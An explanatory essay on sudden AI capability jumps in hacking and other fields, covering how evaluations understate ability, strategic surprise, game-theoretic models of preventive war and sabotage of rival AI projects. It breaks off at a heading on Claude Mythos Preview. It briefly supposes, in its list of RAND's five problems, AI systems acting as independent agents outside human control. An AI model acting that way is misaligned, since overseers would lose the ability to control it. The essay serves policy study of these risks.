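# Sudden AI gains in hacking, biology and persuasion, and how governments try to anticipate them

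## What a capability jump is and when it becomes a strategic surprise

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger or earlier than the previous trend implied. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and work through long tasks as "agents", using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Governments watch them closely because a few abilities bear directly on security. A model that could break into computer networks, help someone engineer a pathogen or change minds on a large scale might shift the balance between states, or between attackers and their targets, before anyone had prepared.

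A strategic surprise is a development that decision makers did not expect, and that overturns their planning assumptions and forces a major response. If the right officials expected a capability jump, it is not a strategic surprise. Progress that stays on trend can still be one if the people in charge were not following the trend.

### Four things that people call a jump

Sometimes a capability jump is a score well above the existing trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months on hacking tasks, and two later models then scored well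 above that trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of faster progress. Three months before the February estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months, so the size of a jump depends partly on which estimate of normal progress it is compared with.

A model can also start to succeed at a practical task while every score stays on trend. A partial break-in is of little use to an attacker, and the first model to complete a full one may be only slightly better than the last model that failed. AISI saw one such first success in its simulated networks, from a newer checkpoint (saved version) of a model it had already tested, so there was no new release to alert anyone.

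Access to a capability can jump even when the best models have not improved. If the price of running a capable model collapses, many more people gain an ability that only a few had. The same happens when a developer publishes an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, and nobody can recall them. Open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. When an open model matches what closed models could already do, charts of frontier performance don't show the change.

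Finally, people can discover an ability that a model already had. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of chain-of-thought prompting. Large models solved more mathematical word problems, without retraining, when the prompt led them to write out the intermediate steps. The jump happens when someone makes the discovery, which may be after the model's release, and it applies at once to every copy in circulation.

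### How steady progress can look sudden

Some apparent leaps come from multiplying probabilities. The simulated corporate break-in in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* has 32 steps. If each step of an attack that long succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, and a single failure ended the attempt, the chance of completing the attack would be *p*³².

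| Success per step | Success at all 32 steps | Average steps completed before a failure | Length of attack at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 14 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | 69 steps |

From the top row to the bottom, success per step rises by nine percentage points, and success at the whole attack rises more than twentyfold. If an observer records only completed attacks, models seem to go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, perhaps within a couple of generations. Counting completed steps instead shows a fairly steady rise from about 9 to about 27.

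The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), derived from the same assumptions. It gives the number of steps a model can chain with an overall success rate of *s* as roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). When accuracy is near 100%, halving the error rate per step about doubles that number. So the last few percentage points of accuracy, which look like diminishing returns on a test of short questions, add the most to the length of task a model can complete. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) makes the same point in terms of time. If an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, its success rate has a half-life, and doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success.

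Real attacks break these assumptions, and the effects don't always run in the same direction. One error can make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running sum as words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, so it probably matters less for current frontier models, which generally work that way.

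Agents can also recover from failed steps. Suppose a failure only causes a delay, and the agent gets one more independent try at each failed step. A step that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on a single try then succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the whole attack's chance of success rises from 3 per cent to 72 per cent with no improvement in the model.

A bottleneck can cause a real discontinuity, not just an apparent one produced by the arithmetic. Suppose a model always succeeds at 31 of the attack's 32 steps and always fails at the other. Its average success rate per step is about 97 per cent, so the formula would predict that it completes the attack about 36 per cent of the time, but it never does. Once a later model learns the missing step, the completion rate rises from zero to 100 per cent, while the average per step rises by only about 3 percentage points.

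How an AI agent's risk of failure changes over the course of a realistic task remains unsettled. Ord's half-life model, which treats that risk as constant, fitted the data of METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, about as well as METR's own curve did. Ord abandoned the model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton seemed to show the risk falling during a task for every model. Zhao (2026) then proved, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that curves of this kind cannot establish that the risk falls. If some tasks are harder than others, a mixture of tasks with constant risks can produce the same curve, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps lowered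 accuracy on the same first steps, which directly contradicts the assumption that steps are independent.

This matters most at the extremes. Ord points out that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task an agent completes 99 per cent of the time. So the 32-step calculation is a poor way to predict when a particular attack will start to work, though it does show how a threshold effect arises.

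### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden gains for years. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition was a standard example. GPT-3 and LaMDA, early language models from OpenAI and Google, scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply, GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues conceded that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that an underlying measure of error improved while the score was still near chance. But they doubted that this fully explained the jumps, which also appeared on classification tasks, where there are no intermediate steps for the scoring to miss.

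In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made that concession the main explanation. They used the same arithmetic as in the 32-step attack, with digits in place of steps. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, smooth gains per digit produce a sharp rise in the score. (They acknowledge in a footnote that the digits are not really independent.) When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the models improved gradually instead of suddenly. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

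This settles less for security purposes than it might seem to. An exploit, a method of using a software flaw to make a system do what it should not, either works or does not, so an all-or-nothing score such as exact match reflects what matters to an attacker. A measure that improves smoothly gives warning only if somebody chose it beforehand and was watching it.

Later work has also reported exceptions to the "mirage" account. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, reports that the tipping point still appeared on two broad exams under continuous scoring. It came when pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. Chance in training also seems to play a part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models learned addition from different random starting points, and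 their scores fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure.

Performance on a particular task is often hard to predict from scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with scale on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, reversed direction or improved suddenly. The same task could also improve predictably in one laboratory's set-up and irregularly in another's. Prediction has improved since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a learned predictor that forecast accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this literature, concludes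 that better metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it.

Governments worry about the one task that departs sharply from the rest, so an average error over 66 tasks doesn't quite meet their needs either. Any forecast is also possible only if someone has already written a test for the ability.

### What a test can establish

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it usually does or what its developer allows. Evaluators write tasks with checkable answers, give the model suitable tools and a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), let it attempt each task several times and score the results. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the model's best performance. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may be due only to clumsy tools, a poor prompt or too small a budget. When elicitation is weak, the score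 is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far off that bound can be by giving six frontier models much larger token budgets than usual and letting them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points. That figure rests on only 12 problems and varied considerably between models, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, rose as much with a larger budget. On the software test SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already generous, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. An evaluator who gives every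 model the same small budget may therefore understate the newest model most, making a capability jump look smaller than it is.

The lower bound applies to the model's ability in the test, not to real-world harm. In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right. A hacker often gets that kind of feedback right away, because an attempt to break into a system either works or fails. Somebody working with living organisms may wait far longer for it.

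Tests also become less informative as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models (five by default) score close to the maximum and their scores can't be reliably told apart. The paper examined 60 widely used benchmarks and, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, found high or very high saturation in 29.

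A saturated test can show that a model is good but not how good it is. Suppose that success per step rises from 99 per cent to 99.9, with the steps independent as before. On five-step tasks the score rises from 95 per cent to 99.5, a difference that a test of a hundred questions can hardly distinguish from luck. On a 500-step task, the success rate rises from under 1 per cent to about 61. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Understanding AI, an online publication, concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. AISI has kept its hacking scores comparable by holding models to a low token limit, which understates what they can do.

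Decisions usually depend on thresholds and lower bounds. A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which stronger precautions are supposed to apply. A lower bound on a model's capability can show that the model has crossed a threshold, but it cannot by itself show that the model has not, which is the conclusion people generally want before a release.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it, as a difference or as a ratio. If 10 novices in 100 manage something with a search engine and 15 in 100 manage it with a model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. It is a fact about people and model together, so a model can ace an examination and still add little for someone who lacks equipment or practised hands. (McFadyen and colleagues use the same word for a rise in a model's own score, which is a different quantity.)

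### When a jump becomes a strategic surprise

Whether a capability jump is a strategic surprise depends on how it affects governments, which these measurements don't cover. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, defines strategic technological surprises as developments that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions", alter a strategic domain and so require a major response. The development must surprise people who shape policy, even if some experts expected it. Officials can be surprised even after a warning, because they received it too early, thought the event improbable or disliked what it implied for their plans.

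They classify such surprises by the stage of a technology's life at which each arises, and acknowledge that a real case may fit several stages.

| Category | What catches decision makers out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A breakthrough overturns accepted science | Penicillin; prions |
| Timing | An innovation arrives at an unexpected date | The Soviet atomic bomb |
| Novel application | People put a technology to a use its makers never intended | Hobby drones in the war in Ukraine |
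| Diffusion | A technology spreads faster or further than norms can follow | Smartphones; Facebook |
| Later effects | Consequences appear long after the invention | The printing press; asbestos |
| Compounding | The effect depends on other technologies or social changes | The internet, once people had computers and smartphones |

The Soviet atomic bomb is the closest match to an AI score above trend. The Soviets tested it in August 1949, at least five years before American intelligence expected. The shock was one of several influences that pushed the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. An open-weight model that makes a frontier ability widely available looks more like a surprise of diffusion, and a hidden ability that someone discovers in an old model resembles a novel application.

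Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, fits none of the six comfortably. Langan Riekhof and Lin classify it as unexpected behaviour, a category from an older list of defence surprises, because the launch did not demonstrate anything people had thought impossible. Americans were startled that a country they considered backward had launched a satellite first.

DeepSeek is on that older list too, and is the paper's main case study. When the Chinese company launched its R1 model in 2025, it upset an assumption in Washington that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked, since publications, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened. American export controls had cut Chinese engineers off from the best chips, so they wrote software closely fitted to the hardware they had. Outsiders who thought progress depended on better chips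 had not considered that. On this account, officials were surprised more because they did not know what researchers knew than because R1 departed from any trend.

Langan Riekhof and Lin add that whether a development is a strategic surprise depends partly on the response to it. In their view, a development is strategic if it warrants a major shift in policy. Policymakers choose how to react, so whether it counts is "a somewhat discretionary decision". Sputnik is seen as important partly because of the US response, which included creating the research agency now called DARPA in 1958. Even a modest gain can become a strategic event if a government reacts so strongly that its rivals must plan around the reaction. But a government might also ignore an AI system that endangered it, and if the response settles the matter, there would be no strategic surprise until the damage occurred. The formal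 definition avoids this problem because it covers developments that *require* a major response, whether or not anyone makes one. That reading is more useful for dangerous AI capabilities, although officials must then judge what response a jump requires while they still disagree about its size.

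## How a sudden gain could destabilise relations between states

A government that expects a rival to make a sudden gain in AI may act before the gain arrives, so the expectation can cause a crisis even if the gain never happens. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, described this danger and several others in a February 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre (2025) presented the argument to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*.

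NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), an account of a presentation by Mitre, lists five problems. AGI might suddenly yield a decisive "wonder weapon". More slowly, it might shift the balance of power towards the states that adopt it best. It might help people with no expertise build weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might begin to act as independent agents in world affairs, outside human control. And the race for AGI might itself make conflict more likely. According to the account, progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that hurries its own AI projects for fear of a rival's wonder weapon adds to the instability created by the race.

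### The advantage of being first

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a hacking tool. Suppose a company announces that its next model can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans in the field. A state with such a model might exploit the flaws in a rival's networks so thoroughly that the rival could not retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", after the "splendid first strike" of nuclear strategy, which would destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch them.

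The advantage comes from having the model first. If both states got it in the same week, each could use it to find and repair its own flaws, and the strike might well fail. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, explain how a short lead could grow. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if all those copies only made progress ten times faster, a state would get a decade of development in a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

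They divide the weapons that might follow into two tiers. Some would leave the enemy's nuclear deterrent intact but give their owner a sweeping advantage, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. Others would give one state a "strategic monopoly" by neutralising the deterrent. This could happen if sensors revealed submarines under water, AI located every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence proved effective.

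This describes what a weapon would do without giving a technical path to building one. In the recorded version of the testimony, Mitre urges the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", which implies that nobody has yet identified one. So the argument is about planning for something that officials cannot rule out. Mitre's second problem also weakens the argument somewhat, because the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than achieving it first. But rivals may act on the possibility of a wonder weapon, and that part of the argument holds even if the weapon turns out to be impossible.

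### Why a rival might attack before the gain takes effect

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational leaders still fail to agree on one. Sometimes they have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. In other cases neither side is hiding anything, but neither can trust the other to keep the bargain later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

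*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power is the common cause of several kinds of commitment problem.

Two states, A and B, share an income of 1 in every period, perhaps from a disputed territory. They can agree on a division each period or fight once, after which the winner takes the whole income for ever. Fighting costs each side 0.1 a period from then on. Both states value next period's income at 0.9 of this period's (the discount factor), so an income of 1 for ever is worth 10 today. B has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, which makes fighting worth (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 4.0 to B.

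Now suppose A is about to finish an AI system that will raise A's chance of prevailing from 0.5 to 0.8. Next period, fighting will be worth only (0.2 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0 to B, and A, knowing this, will offer B no more. Even if A gives B the entire income this period, peace will be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9 to B. Fighting now is worth 4.0, so B attacks.

Both sides lose by fighting before the jump. If A could commit to giving B 45 per cent of the income for ever, B would get 4.5 and A would get 5.5, while war is worth 4.0 to each. But after the jump A could get 7.0 by fighting, so B has no reason to believe A's promise.

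If A's chance instead rises in steps of 0.05 until it reaches 0.8, B ends up just as weak but never has a reason to attack.

| B's chance of prevailing now | What fighting now is worth to B | The most that peace can be worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| 45% | 3.5 | 3.70 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| 35% | 2.5 | 2.80 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.35 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.90 |
| 20% (no further change) | 1.0 | 1.90 |

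At each step, B loses so little by waiting that A can compensate it from that period's income. If the odds start even, war becomes the better choice for B once its chance of winning would fall by more than about 6.7 percentage points in one period. A period is the time the two states need to agree on a new division and carry it out, so a gain is dangerously sudden if it shifts the odds too far before they can do so.

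B can do better by fighting even when it isn't sure the jump is coming. If the jump will come next period or not at all, fighting is better once B thinks the probability of a jump is above about 22 per cent.

The example depends on strong assumptions. Each state acts as a single rational player and knows the odds, no third party intervenes, and B cannot receive more than the whole income in any period. A also makes all the offers, but this isn't essential, because peace would still be worth only 3.7 to B if B kept everything that the two saved by avoiding war after the jump. Two other assumptions matter more for AI, and the first is that an attack settles the contest for good. Bombing a data centre might only delay A, because its engineers would still know how to build the system. A one-year delay is worth much less to B than fixing the odds permanently.

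The other is the damage a war would do to B. If that damage exceeded 0.4 a period, B would prefer peace even with the jump coming. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, but secretly corrupting a rival's software might do the attacker almost none. So between nuclear powers, the commitment problem is a better reason to expect sabotage than invasion.

Leaders have faced this temptation before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear arsenals.

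*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays on what might happen in such a race. In one, Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at RAND, points out that a state with a motive to attack must also decide that force will work without unacceptable harm to itself. China might not even want to stop an American project, since it could let the Americans develop AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use.

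### Nuclear forces and the orders that reach them

A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy has struck first. First-strike stability exists when neither side, even in a crisis, sees an advantage in going first. Fearon illustrates the opposite case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, but they can't help here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed the first time.

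AI might push nuclear powers towards this situation by helping one of them find the other's weapons. Destroying all of those weapons would still be difficult, though. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker can find and destroy each with 99 per cent reliability, independently of the rest, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city.

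That arithmetic doesn't apply to an attack on communications, because one success could cut off many launchers at once. A jump in hacking ability could therefore alarm a nuclear power even if its submarines are well hidden. The system at risk, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), carries warnings of attack to leaders and orders to the forces. James Fearon, the political scientist who used the gunslinger analogy, returned to the subject in an essay for Kreps and colleagues. He was not much alarmed, because states already keep large parts of these systems off outside networks and could do so more rigorously. Where they must use radio, they could combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. The effects of such an attack would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back.

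The precautions can themselves be dangerous. Fearon suggests that a state could program its missiles before launch so that they need no further contact, and compares this to *Dr. Strangelove*. A state could also hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, in orbit or inside the enemy's territory. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. These measures make retaliation more certain, but they also give leaders less control over their weapons or add new weapons to monitor. A state might take such precautions because it believed a rival's AI might be able to disarm it, even if the AI could not.

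### Misjudging what the other side has

Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 with incompatible ideas of who would win. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own untested army had improved. If the Russians had known what Japan knew, Fearon argues, they might have offered concessions that Japan would have accepted. But they would not have believed Japan if it had announced its strength, and Japan would have lost part of its advantage if it had explained how it planned to win.

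A hacking advantage is even harder to reveal. If a weapon relies on an unknown software flaw, showing it to an enemy lets the enemy fix the flaw. This makes a real advantage hard to prove and allows states without one to bluff. Outsiders may be just as unsure about a company's model. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, everyone else had to judge its hacking ability from second-hand accounts. Even testing usually establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a frightened government may imagine that it can do more.

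In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps concludes that if the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else has, a faster and more open race might be safer because states would get through that period sooner. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that fast competition leads companies and states to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector.

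The commitment problem raises another difficulty for Kreps's proposal. In the worked example, both states know everything, and B still attacks. Powell finds something similar in the origins of the Second World War. Britain and France were unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made ever larger concessions. After the occupation of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him, which made it more willing to fight. Openness can correct a mistaken fear, but if a rival is about to make a large and sudden gain, openness will confirm the fear and may reveal when the gain will happen.

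### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose turning the incentive to strike early into a form of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state seeking dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, which should deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they recognise it, because a large AI project is much easier to sabotage than to protect.

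The sabotage could escalate by stages. A state would begin with espionage against a developer's staff and offices. It might then interfere covertly, for instance by degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. It would next move to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then to physical strikes on the same targets, and finally to broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Building a data centre deep underground would not solve the problem. Construction would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies, hackers and saboteurs could still get at the project during that time.

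The analogy with nuclear deterrence fails because of timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after an enemy attacks, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it must recognise a dangerous project early. Mueller thinks outsiders will struggle to monitor progress towards AGI with any precision. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, observe that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking on a rival would mean prying into its military and economic secrets.

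Hendrycks and colleagues answer that espionage is easy, since a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might one day carry these out and report only whether a site was obeying the rules, keeping its secrets safe, though they admit this idea is speculative. A spy can probably find out that a large training run is under way, but often even the developers cannot predict which abilities will emerge from it. A rival would therefore have to decide whether to attack knowing little more than the size of the run and rumours about it.

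Attribution is another difficulty, because the secrecy the proposal recommends can defeat its purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. But a developer who blames the damage on bad luck will try again. Worse, a government might blame a rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate. Their answer is that each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, even though particular acts may stay secret. That could make the general threat credible, but it would not help a government decide whether a given fault was an attack.

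Mueller warns that the more extreme attacks could escalate into a major war. A victim may also decide that damaging the attacker's AI industry in return is too weak a punishment, and threaten something bigger. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this danger by spelling out the stages of escalation in advance, improving cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles, and building data centres far from cities. They would also keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. Brundage's contribution to Kreps and colleagues suggests a further improvement. He distinguishes a strike launched out of general alarm from a threat to enforce safety standards that everyone has agreed on. Under such standards, a developer would at least know what would provoke an attack.

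No such standards exist, and sabotage may be very cheap. Mueller notes that a state has little reason to hold back from an attack that costs almost nothing, even if the chance of success is tiny. Rivals would then probably interfere with each other constantly, which may be better than war but is less stable than the nuclear comparison suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. Powell gives a reason to agree with them, since a state may eventually prefer to fight if deterring a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove it.

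### The case against a decisive weapon

Fearon's essay in Kreps and colleagues is the most thorough argument against the idea that AGI could give one state mastery over another. It starts with the example of North Korea. The country has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. Now it is quite secure against invasion, and America, despite its enormous superiority in soldiers, tanks and warheads, hasn't even been able to stop its nuclear programme.

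Fearon describes nuclear weapons as turning conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions. States bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the side with the better army. AI could make a state's army or economy much stronger without changing this. If so, the worked example overstates the danger to B, because A's chance of taking everything by force stays well below 80 per cent as long as B can destroy A's cities.

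To escape retaliation, A would need a disarming strike or an almost perfect defence, and it would need to be nearly certain that either would work. It could not rehearse, so thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and any estimate of the odds would come from simulations full of assumptions that nobody could check. Cheap decoys would make A's task harder still, and even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat. This objection doesn't depend on how clever the AI is, because A would still lack information and a way to test its plan.

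Cyberattacks are also less decisive because victims recover. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, set the programme back without ending it. Fearon accepts that the damage could last longer if an attack ruined weapons as well as communications. But hacking may also discourage military attacks, because a general who suspects that the enemy is inside the army's own networks can't be sure that a complicated operation will go to plan.

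The sceptics' last argument is that a sudden gain would take time to have an effect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies change the world only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to them, which may take decades. Fearon makes a similar argument about armies. If an AI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to build factories, train units and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use it. Rivals would see much of this happening and could respond. A sudden gain in the laboratory would reach the battlefield in a series of steps, as in the peaceful version of the worked example.

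This argument is convincing for drones and economic power, but much less so for hacking. Software needs no factory, and a small team could use a new exploit within days. Slow institutions mostly hurt the defender in hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of power grids and water systems may leave known flaws unrepaired for years, because they can't shut the equipment down or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

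Fearon concedes that an AI advantage could improve a first strike's chance of success until the other side adjusted its forces. He thinks a deliberate attempt would still be unlikely, but in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He also accepts that a state that could both protect its own networks and blind its enemy's might gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a short time. An attack on Taiwan is the obvious worry, because a temporary advantage may be enough for a state that wants to seize territory quickly. The sceptics make a strong case that AI will not let one nuclear power conquer another, but they are less convincing when they argue that it won't help to start a war.

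### What American practitioners expect

Much therefore depends on what officials believe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, and this group's median service was ten years. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and their recommendations rather than at random, so it probably reached people with an unusual interest in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, supported the work.

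Fifty-four per cent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 per cent expected it to reduce the risk, and 27 per cent were uncertain. Respondents were more divided on how AI would reshape conflict in general. The largest group (32 per cent) was unsure, 23 per cent foresaw new conflict between great powers, 19 per cent foresaw more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 per cent expected no significant change. The published findings do not measure belief in a wonder weapon or a disarming strike.

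The military danger respondents ranked highest was AI that drives decisions faster than human commanders can follow, which 62 per cent put among their top three concerns. Of the 42 people who answered the questions on nuclear weapons, half were worried about putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and 21 per cent viewed it positively. Their leading fears, each in the top three for 62 per cent, were a mistaken or ambiguous recommendation from an AI system and people's tendency to trust such a system when time is short. In written comments, they described a false warning that rushes leaders into using nuclear weapons. Some also worried that a weak state might build a system to launch its weapons automatically after an attack, and that the system would malfunction.

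This path to war differs from the wonder weapon because no state has to gain an advantage, and a state's own AI can do the damage. It resembles Fearon's crisis, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, but it leaves less time to discover a mistake.

The survey's findings on hacking support both sides of the debate. Among the 42 people who answered that section, 57 per cent expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, although 81 per cent also thought that every kind of cyber defence was very likely to improve within five years. The answers on military adoption support the sceptics, since respondents saw scattered data, slow procurement and a shortage of skilled people as bigger obstacles than the technology itself. But when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the full group about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, the most common answer was speed of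 response, at 59 per cent. Slow institutions would therefore delay the American response to another country's powerful new weapon as well as the deployment of an American one.

The incentive to strike early depends just as much on what officials in Beijing believe about American AI, but the survey had only American respondents, so it provides no evidence about those beliefs.

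## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in hacking ability of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

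Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If this is right, any developer that makes a model much better at programming may also make it much better at hacking, whether or not it wants to.

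### Why Anthropic withheld the model

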